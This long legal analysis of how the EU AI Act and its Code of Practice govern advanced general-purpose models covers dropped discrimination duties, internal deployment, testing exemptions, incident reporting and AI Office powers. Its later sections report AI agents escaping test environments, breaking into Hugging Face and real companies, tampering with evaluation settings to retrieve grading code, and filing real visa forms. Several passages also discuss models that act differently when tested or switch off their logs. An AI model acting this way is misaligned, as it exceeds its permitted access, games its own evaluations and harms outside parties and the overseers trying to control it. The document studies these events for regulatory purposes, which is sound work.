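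Signing the code has some practical advantages. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce a fine because of commitments a company has carried out. It expects companies that don't sign to explain how their own measures meet the law, perhaps by comparing them with the code point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, however, because following it does not create a presumption of conformity. This slightly weakens the case for signing, but it also lets the AI Office find a signatory's safety work inadequate. If DeepSeek supplies a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must carry out the same assessment as Anthropic, but it can choose a different way to prove that it has done so.

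## Do the rules for these models neglect fundamental rights?

Discrimination is not one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice's safety chapter must assess. It was on the list until March 2025, when the independent experts drafting the code removed it. Civil-society groups and several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act complained that the rules for the most capable models now dealt with catastrophes and left people's rights to the companies' discretion.

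### From requirement to appendix

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Large-scale discrimination | Privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Required | Not on the required list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Required, if illegal | On a list of additional risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | In an appendix of other risks | In the same appendix |
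| Final code, July 2025 | Four | Developers must consider risks to rights, but decide whether any is systemic | The same |

The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the six risks in the first draft as cyber offences, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) wanted the experts to delete "large-scale", because developers might otherwise neglect discrimination against small minorities, who most need the right to non-discrimination.

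The experts instead narrowed the risk in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which required developers to assess "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and excluded deliberate misuse. They were thinking of cases where many organisations use a model for important automated decisions, or where a model passes on its bias to the many products other companies build on it.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". Developers still had to assess a risk listed there if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it and if the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

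Because of the move, the third draft required developers to define an unacceptable level only for the four named risks, whereas the second draft had required this for every risk they identified. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also noted that outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had selected, so nobody else had to question a developer's decision to leave out discrimination.

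The final code is a little better. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers start their search from a list of risk types that includes fundamental rights. They therefore have to look for such risks, but may conclude that none is serious or specific enough to count. The experts also kept discriminatory bias on the list of tendencies that can contribute to other risks, so a developer may have to study a model's bias without ever treating discrimination as a risk in itself.

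### The lawmakers object

Soon after the third draft appeared, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology. Seven were current or former members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had co-led its work on the Act. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states' governments during Spain's Council presidency. They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary". Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also quotes this phrase.

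The negotiators wrote that they had never intended this. They said the code might now miss, for example, a widely used model that adopts extreme political positions, helps a foreign government interfere in an election or contributes to discrimination. They also argued that a code of practice could not narrow the risks that Parliament and the Council had agreed on, because under EU case law only the legislature can decide the essential rules of a law.

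"Entirely voluntary" was an overstatement, because the third draft did require developers to assess some other risks. The constitutional argument is also limited, because the code does not change the Act. The experts wrote in the third draft's preamble that a gap in the code would not release developers from their legal duty to assess systemic risks. In practice, though, the Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, so signatories have little reason to do more than it requires.

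Civil-society groups raised similar objections in a joint letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They focused on the downgrading of fundamental rights and of the risks from sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in the drafting, thought the text was moving further from the spirit of the Act.

The final code did not satisfy the critics in Parliament. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Benifei and four other members accused the Commission of allowing late changes that weakened risk assessment and removed public transparency measures. Transparency matters because outsiders cannot challenge a company's decision to ignore discrimination unless they know about it.

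### Is discrimination specific to advanced models?

The experts gave two reasons for the change in the third draft. They had limited the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other laws and other parts of the AI Act dealt better with the risks they had removed. They stressed that the removed risks were serious.

The first reason has a firm basis in the Act. Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, but it also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The chairs repeated this point in the statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They asked the Commission to state clearly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

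The negotiators read the Act differently. In their view, a model's capabilities determine whether it falls under the stricter rules, and the developer of a covered model must assess every large-scale risk it poses, including risks to rights. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which applies the capabilities condition to the risk itself, while Article 51 separately sets out which models are covered.

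But the negotiators' best argument also comes from Article 51. It lets the Commission apply the stricter rules to a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, taking into account its number of users. If only risks from frontier capabilities counted, the developer of a popular model without those capabilities might have no systemic risks to assess. Lawmakers presumably did not mean the stricter rules to have so little effect on such models. Recital 110, which lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks, also supports the negotiators, though it cannot override the definition.

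Even if the experts read the definition correctly, discrimination may still meet the test. CDT cites research which found that larger language models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. This is evidence that bias does not simply disappear as models improve. But the research covers one American dialect and models that are now several generations old, and a problem that grows with scale may also exist in small models.

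There is a better argument for including discrimination. No sensible company would let a weak chatbot choose its staff, so the chatbot's bias would do limited damage. Once a model can read thousands of applications, conduct interviews and write convincing reasons for its choices, many employers may delegate the work to it, and the same bias could then affect applicants across Europe. The harm would then depend on the model's advanced capabilities, although the bias is old. The experts likewise kept manipulation on the list even though people manipulated each other long before AI.

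The definition is therefore a reason to check whether a particular risk of discrimination is specific enough, but not to assume that it isn't. Under the final code, a company decides for itself whether such a risk qualifies, and it would have less work to do if it decided that the risk did not.

### Do other laws fill the gap?

The experts' second reason was that other rules cover these risks better. They pointed to the AI Act's chapters on systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant digital companies. They did not mention the EU's equality directives, which ban discrimination in employment whether a person or a program makes the decision.

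Suppose the supermarket chain's recruitment software runs on a large language model, and the model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names. A rejected applicant who found out could sue the supermarket under equality law. The supermarket could stop using the software but could not retrain the model. The software company could remove names from the applications before the model scores them, but the model might still infer someone's origin from their school or languages. Only the model's developer can correct the bias for every product built on the model.

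CDT makes a similar point about the high-risk rules. A system built on a very capable model may not be high-risk. If it is, its provider only has to reduce the risks it can reasonably address, and few private companies have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. CDT slightly overstates the difficulty, because a provider can choose a less biased model or correct its output. But the provider needs information to do this. The third draft required developers to document how they had looked for bias in their data, but not to tell the companies that build on their models.

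The delay to the high-risk rules has also weakened the experts' argument. Model developers' duties are already in force, but the rules meant to address discrimination by recruitment software will not apply until December 2027.

The other laws cover only parts of the problem. The GDPR protects personal data, but the European Data Protection Board has said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model itself contains personal data. The Digital Markets Act does not require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights. The experts' argument about sexual images has become stronger because the AI Act's ban on systems that generate them has applied since 2 December 2026.

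### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The DSA is a 2022 law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. As *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* explains, these services must regularly assess and reduce systemic risks in areas such as illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public health and child safety.

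When the experts cited the DSA in 2025, it did not impose these duties on any chatbot in its own right. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users, which is more than three times the threshold. The duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

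"Systemic risk" means different things in the AI Act and the DSA. In *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA*, Theodoros Karathanasis explains that the AI Act bases it on a model's capabilities and on how risks spread through the products built on the model, whereas the DSA focuses on the platform. The DSA does not require a risk to be specific to advanced AI, so if ChatGPT advised women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men, OpenAI could not dismiss the problem by showing that an older chatbot did the same.

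The DSA also lets outsiders scrutinize ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* notes that vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's remedies work. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface. OpenAI must also publish a repository of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT. The Code of Practice gives researchers no comparable right to data.

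However, the designation covers ChatGPT, not every product that uses OpenAI's models. It would not cover the supermarket's recruitment software or a chatbot with 40 million users. CDT also cites a warning, from an analysis of the first risk assessments under the DSA, that platforms had focused on what their users post and too little on the design of their own services. That would be a serious weakness in an assessment of ChatGPT, since the model itself writes the answers.

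The two laws can also overlap. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a model is part of a designated service, a developer that follows the DSA should be presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Loss of control is probably such a risk, because the DSA deals mainly with the effects of online services on their users and on public life. For ChatGPT, the DSA therefore usefully adds to the protection of rights, but it is a poor substitute for the code's safety assessment.

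### Do safety and rights compete?

Rules on loss of control conflict little with rules on discrimination. The first two drafts required developers to assess both risks, and the requirements for one did not weaken those for the other. Both rely on many of the same measures, including access to the model, independent testers, incident reports and an official who can ask difficult questions. Tests for either risk are also less reliable if a model recognises them, since it could behave fairly during a bias test and unfairly afterwards.

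The code bases its risk tiers on what a model can do. This works for bioweapons but not for discrimination, because bias is a tendency rather than an ability. A developer could instead give the model thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and set a limit on how far the model's scores may differ. This test would find bias that could spread to many products, though it would not establish whether a particular employer had broken the law.

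Competition for staff is more likely. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, within a team of 200 working on the whole Act. An expert on cyberattacks cannot easily do the work of an expert on discrimination, so on a fixed budget the Office has to choose which to hire. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported in May that the AI Omnibus would strengthen the Office's powers over AI built into very large platforms and search engines, which would add to its work.

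A staff shortage could reasonably lead the AI Office to investigate a possible bioweapons risk before a biased chatbot. It is a weaker reason to leave discrimination off the list of named risks, because the developer does most of the assessment at its own expense. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years. A review in mid-2027 could restore discrimination as a fifth risk, several months before the high-risk rules for recruitment software begin to apply.

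## Does the law apply to models in testing, in internal use or in military hands?

A toymaker can set fire to prototype dolls in its laboratory without telling any authority. EU product law generally begins to apply when a company offers a product on the market, because until then the product can hurt only the company's own staff, whom workplace-safety law protects. The AI Act's legal basis in the single market is another reason to leave prototypes out, since they have not yet reached that market.

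An AI model can harm outsiders well before its release. Its developer may test it on computers that turn out to have internet access, someone may steal it, or staff may use it for months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, and that the models companies keep to themselves are often their most capable. Google DeepMind built a coding agent, AlphaEvolve, on its Gemini models and then used it to make training those models more efficient. A hidden flaw in such an agent might spread to its successors before any customer saw them.

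### What Article 2 includes and excludes

Article 2 sets the Act's scope. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to:

- providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, and providers that place general-purpose models on that market
- deployers of AI systems that are based or located in the EU
- providers and deployers elsewhere, if someone uses their system's output in the EU

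Two other paragraphs exempt research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that someone builds and puts into service purely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. This second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying recruitment software on real applicants.

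The Act defines "putting into service" only for systems, and Article 2(1) covers model providers only when they place a model on the market. A company that starts using its own system has arguably put it into service, but the Act does not clearly treat a model the same way. This matters because the duties on deception and loss of control apply to models.

### Four arguments for covering internal use

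Pistillo wrote his analysis for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, but offers four arguments that it does.

The most direct argument that the Act covers internal use relies on Article 3(11), which defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use by a deployer "or for own use in the Union". An American developer that gives a new coding agent to its engineers in Dublin is arguably putting it into service under this definition.

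Pistillo also argues that the developer may be placing the agent on the market. The Act defines this as supplying a system or model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. In its guide to product law, the Commission interprets commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation expressly includes use in a company's own business. Pistillo admits this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". It would also remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service".

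His other two arguments don't depend on how the developer supplies the agent. The Dublin office uses the agent under its own authority, which fits the definition of a deployer. If the agent runs only in California but sends its research results to Dublin, someone is using its output in the EU.

### Three objections

The most serious objection to applying the Act to internal use is its strict wording for models. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model. Pistillo answers with Recital 97, which says that a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, most models in internal use would be covered, since a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work.

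This is a reasonable answer, but it rests on a non-binding recital. Under the same recital, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the office's invoices would probably be exempt, but a developer would find it harder to argue this for a model that helps build its next commercial product.

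The scientific exemption in Article 2(6) raises a different problem because the Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, so Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research is done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes improving a production process. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to lie in order to study lying would be exempt, but an agent that improves a company's training methods would not.

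The comparison with chemicals law has limits, because some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN. Scientific research is also much broader under the GDPR, where it includes technological development and privately funded work. If a court followed the GDPR instead of chemicals law, far more of an AI company's work could be exempt.

Pistillo sees Article 2(8) as no real objection to covering internal use, because it concerns the period before any deployment, inside or outside the company. That leads to a fairly tidy reading of the three paragraphs:

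| Situation | Does the Act apply, on Pistillo's reading? |
|---|---|
| A developer trains and tests a model that nobody uses yet | No, under Article 2(8) |
| Its staff in the EU start using an agent built on the model | Yes, and the model counts as placed on the market |
| Researchers build and use a model only to study deception | No, under Article 2(6) |
| Staff in the EU use an agent to improve the company's next product | Yes, because this research is product-oriented |
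| The developer releases the model in the EU | Yes |

Apollo Research accepts in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of its analysis, that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models, but it is not persuaded by the objection based on the wording of the provisions on them. The case that the Act covers internal use is good for systems that staff use in Europe and weaker for the models inside those systems. It is weakest for an American company that keeps its best agent in California and sends none of its output to Europe, although the distance would not protect Europeans if that agent escaped.

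The AI Office is at least following the subject. In November it presented a review of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, covering incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment during an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. They reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and datasets.

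An investigation published in August 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI also described an episode on 19 July in which five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

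An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Gemini model treated the credentials it guessed as within the scope of the test.

The agents were taking a test, and OpenAI had not offered Hugging Face a defective product. The case therefore helps show how far the Act reaches.

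### Was the model on the market?

If OpenAI already sold one of the two models in the EU, the law applied to that model. Article 2(8) exempts only testing that happens before release, so Article 55 still applies when a developer runs a released model in its own laboratory.

An unreleased model may also be covered if its developer has released another version of it. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as the same model, so an unreleased version could belong to a model already on the market. This reasoning would not apply to a model from a new run.

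The exemption for testing matters for new models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who say the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

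The wording supports the lawyers' view, because a cybersecurity evaluation of an unreleased model is testing in any ordinary sense. Pistillo's reading doesn't refute that view, since he too leaves testing before deployment outside the Act. He would conclude otherwise only if staff had already begun to use the model for other work.

The best argument against applying the exemption is that Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI had not planned to test its agents on Hugging Face. Read literally, the exemption therefore covers a developer whose agents reach the real world by accident, but not one that tests there on purpose. A court might reject that result, but it would have to depart from the definition to do so.

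### Do the duties begin before release?

The Commission told Soares that the provider of an advanced model must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code of Practice similarly calls for measures throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market.

The Act gives some support to the Commission's view that the duties start before release, since parts of it would make little sense otherwise. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A recital calls for evaluations before release, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin while a model is still in training.

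Article 55 binds "providers", and under the Act a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing. Even the negotiator Brando Benifei, who thinks the Office has the powers it needs, described one of them as a power to restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

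Once a developer releases a model in the EU, the AI Office can reasonably ask how the developer handled risks during development, including any escape from a test. If the developer never releases the model, those who doubt that Article 55 applies have the better argument. A company could then have a serious accident, cancel the release and argue that Article 55 never applied.

This matters less if the company destroys the model, since cancelling a dangerous model is usually the right decision. It matters more if the company keeps the model and uses it to build others.

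### Was it a serious incident?

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition in Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
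- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

There is no sign that the break-in killed or injured anyone. Disruption to a platform that engineers can restore would hardly be irreversible, even if the platform counted as critical infrastructure. The remaining grounds are harm to rights and harm to property.

If the agents reached users' personal data, a failure to protect those data could breach the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right. But according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's 2025 draft guidance makes an infringement reportable only if it significantly interferes with Charter rights on a large scale, for example through discriminatory recruitment software. The guidance concerns high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's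 *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, so it can serve only as an analogy for general-purpose models.

The argument from property depends on whether compromised servers and altered files count as harmed property. DLA Piper notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report its incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that it did but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. OpenAI notified the AI Office, so nobody had to settle the question.

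OpenAI also had a duty to report that did not depend on Article 3(49), because it had signed the Code of Practice. The code gave it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack. That description is closer to what happened than anything in the Act's definition, but the code can't widen that definition for companies that haven't signed it.

Reporting when in doubt should also carry little legal risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

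OpenAI handled an earlier case differently. In May, its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Soares writes that the Act required one, but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

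### Losing control without hurting anyone

The definition depends on harm, so it misses cases in which people lose control of an AI system but no harm follows. On 19 July, for example, five agents interfered with the test that was supposed to measure them, on computers they were not supposed to control. This is alarming for anyone worried about loss of control, but the Act did not require OpenAI to report it if it harmed nobody's health, rights or property. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) also points to misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents that fell below the Act's reporting threshold.

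Anthropic disclosed a milder example in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the US government.

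If a model does this for three months, its developer can learn something important about the model's behaviour and about the developer's own monitoring. But 20 useless visa applications probably do not count as a "serious incident" under Article 3(49).

Older European laws handle near misses better than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, a company must report a data breach to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, so it can't wait to see whether anyone misuses the data. EU aviation law requires pilots and airlines to report events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if it landed safely. The AI Act might have been stronger in this respect if lawmakers had copied more from data-protection law.

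Lawmakers had a reason to set a high threshold for reporting. Agents constantly take small steps that nobody asked for, and if each one required a report, officials would struggle to find the important ones. Requiring reports only for a short list of warning signs, whether or not anyone was harmed, would avoid most of this problem. The list could include an agent leaving its test environment, disabling its monitoring, copying itself or resisting an order to stop.

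*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that, for now, companies decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. It notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face case was voluntary and limited in scope.

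### What could officials enforce in July?

Article 55 had been binding for almost a year when the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The AI Office gained its power to demand access to models on 2 August, days after the break-in (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 31 July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) quoted senior Commission officials as saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

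The Office has since sent both OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. It can ask about the past, but a fine for the July break-in alone would be open to challenge, because the Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. The companies' conduct since August is a safer basis for enforcement. For example, if a developer still runs similar tests with the same weak isolation, the Office could rely on those tests instead of the events in July.

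Other laws applied in the meantime, but none fits well. EU criminal law on hacking requires a person to act intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation for victims. Gori notes that it lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. He thinks this raises the question of whether the developer of an AI agent can simply say it didn't want the agent to escape, or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

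### Armies and intelligence services

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry, an intelligence service or a private contractor.

The Act excludes military and national security uses because of the EU treaties. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the common defence policy has its own chapter with separate procedures. The recital on this exclusion adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force and other military uses of AI. The two traditions behind the Act, data protection and product safety, have similar limits. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside EU law, and the EU's 2006 machinery directive excludes machines specially made for the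 military and those made for temporary use in research laboratories.

The words about private contractors in Article 2(3) probably stem from a dispute in data-protection law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy rules still applied when a government ordered telephone companies to hand over customers' data for national security, because the companies themselves were processing the data. Article 2(3) makes it much harder to use the same reasoning to bring an intelligence service's AI supplier under the Act.

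The boundary is difficult to apply to dual-use systems. If a company makes software that recognises faces in crowds only for an intelligence service, the Act doesn't apply. If the police then borrow it to find a burglar, the Act applies, because law enforcement is not excluded, and the police must make sure that the system complies. If the company sells the software to both from the start, it must meet the Act's requirements, but the intelligence service's own use remains outside the Act. A government could therefore avoid the limits on facial recognition by describing surveillance of a protest as national security, though a court could examine whether it did so honestly.

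The military exclusion mentions only systems, so it does not cover general-purpose models. If a developer sells the same model to hospitals and to an army, the army's targeting system is excluded, but Article 55 still applies to the model. The developer must therefore assess whether the model deceives its testers or might escape control, and any resulting improvements could benefit both customers.

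The AI Office will have an incomplete view of a model in military use. The Code of Practice expects developers to monitor models after release, but an army may run its copy on a secret network where the developer can't see what the model does. The EU treaties also allow governments to withhold information whose disclosure would harm their essential security interests. If the model stopped following orders, the developer might never find out, and even if the developer did, it is unclear whether it would have to tell the AI Office.

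A model made only for an army is even harder to classify. Read literally, the military exclusion does not cover it, because the exclusion applies only to AI systems. But Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security more generally, and it would be odd if the AI Office could supervise a military model but not the weapon built on it. Such a model will therefore probably fall outside the Act entirely, including during tests. If its agents broke out as OpenAI's did, they could still harm civilian targets such as a hospital.

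## Can the AI Office find out what developers do, and make them change it?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, require changes and impose fines. Article 88 of the AI Act makes the Commission solely responsible for such models, so national authorities do not share these powers.

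### From a question to a fine

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model reports that the model used to switch off its logs, but that a new monitor has fixed this. Companies that use the model have told officials otherwise.

The AI Office would start with Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documents a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline.

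If the developer's answers are not good enough, the Office can test the model under Article 92 after consulting the European AI Board, where the member states sit. It can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts. If a model has systemic risk, the Office can also test it to investigate a danger to the EU, even when the developer's paperwork is complete. Testing means officials don't have to rely on the developer's account, though a model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

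Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to correct its documentation or copyright policy without testing the model. It can require safety measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for this harsher step, though a court would surely expect at least as much evidence. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

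Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its defence before imposing a fine. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is punishable on its own, so a developer gains little by withholding information to hide a breach.

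The Commission can fine a developer for breaking Article 55 even if the Commission has not tested the developer's model. It could punish a careless risk assessment from documents alone, but it could not require better safeguards on that evidence. A small testing team therefore limits the Office's power to prevent harm more than its power to punish.

### Who can raise the alarm?

The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve for two years and publish declarations of interest. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter.

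The panel can send the Office an alert about a model by a simple majority vote, and the alert must set out the facts and reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert can lead to requests for information, an evaluation or required measures, and to stricter duties for a model that had not been subject to them. With the support of a third of the panel, or 20 experts, a member acting as rapporteur can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to send the request. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself.

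People who work with the models may notice problems sooner. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The maker of the shoe shop's cloud agent could use that channel if the model's developer refused to explain why the agent's logs kept disappearing.

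Since August, EU law has also protected whistleblowers from retaliation when they report breaches of the AI Act. This should help an engineer in Dublin or Paris, but it will do much less for one in San Francisco, where most of the best-informed potential whistleblowers work.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus left the Office's powers over models largely unchanged and expanded its powers over systems. The Office is now the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, so they would supervise the power company's agent even if the model's developer had also built the agent.

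| Power | Over models | Over the systems it supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Information | On request (Article 91) | By simple request, which a company may decline, or by binding decision |
| Access | Through an interface or source code (Article 92) | It can order access and explanations |
| Searching offices | No express power | Yes, for premises in the EU, with police help if necessary |
| Preserving evidence | No express power | It can order a company to keep data and documents |
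| Usual maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same, but 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices |
| Daily penalties for defiance | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The AI Office has stronger powers to investigate a chatbot than to investigate the model inside it. Officials could seal a company's files to find out whether a chatbot tells users that it is a machine, but Articles 91 to 93 don't let them do so to find out whether the underlying model escaped from a test. The Office may use evidence from a chatbot inspection for the purposes of the AI Act, which arguably include enforcing the rules on models. However, the European Parliament and Council warn in a recital that the Office may not use one power to get around the limits on another.

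The same recitals restrict the sharing of evidence between laws. The Commission may use information it obtains under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. When OpenAI submits its DSA risk assessment of ChatGPT, the AI Office may therefore need OpenAI's permission to use it in a case against the company.

### Enforcement so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then, but the requests showed that it expected companies to have their documents ready.

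Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time. It asked AI developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that one topic was security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. By 12 October the press was reporting that the Commission wanted answers from OpenAI and Anthropic in particular (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

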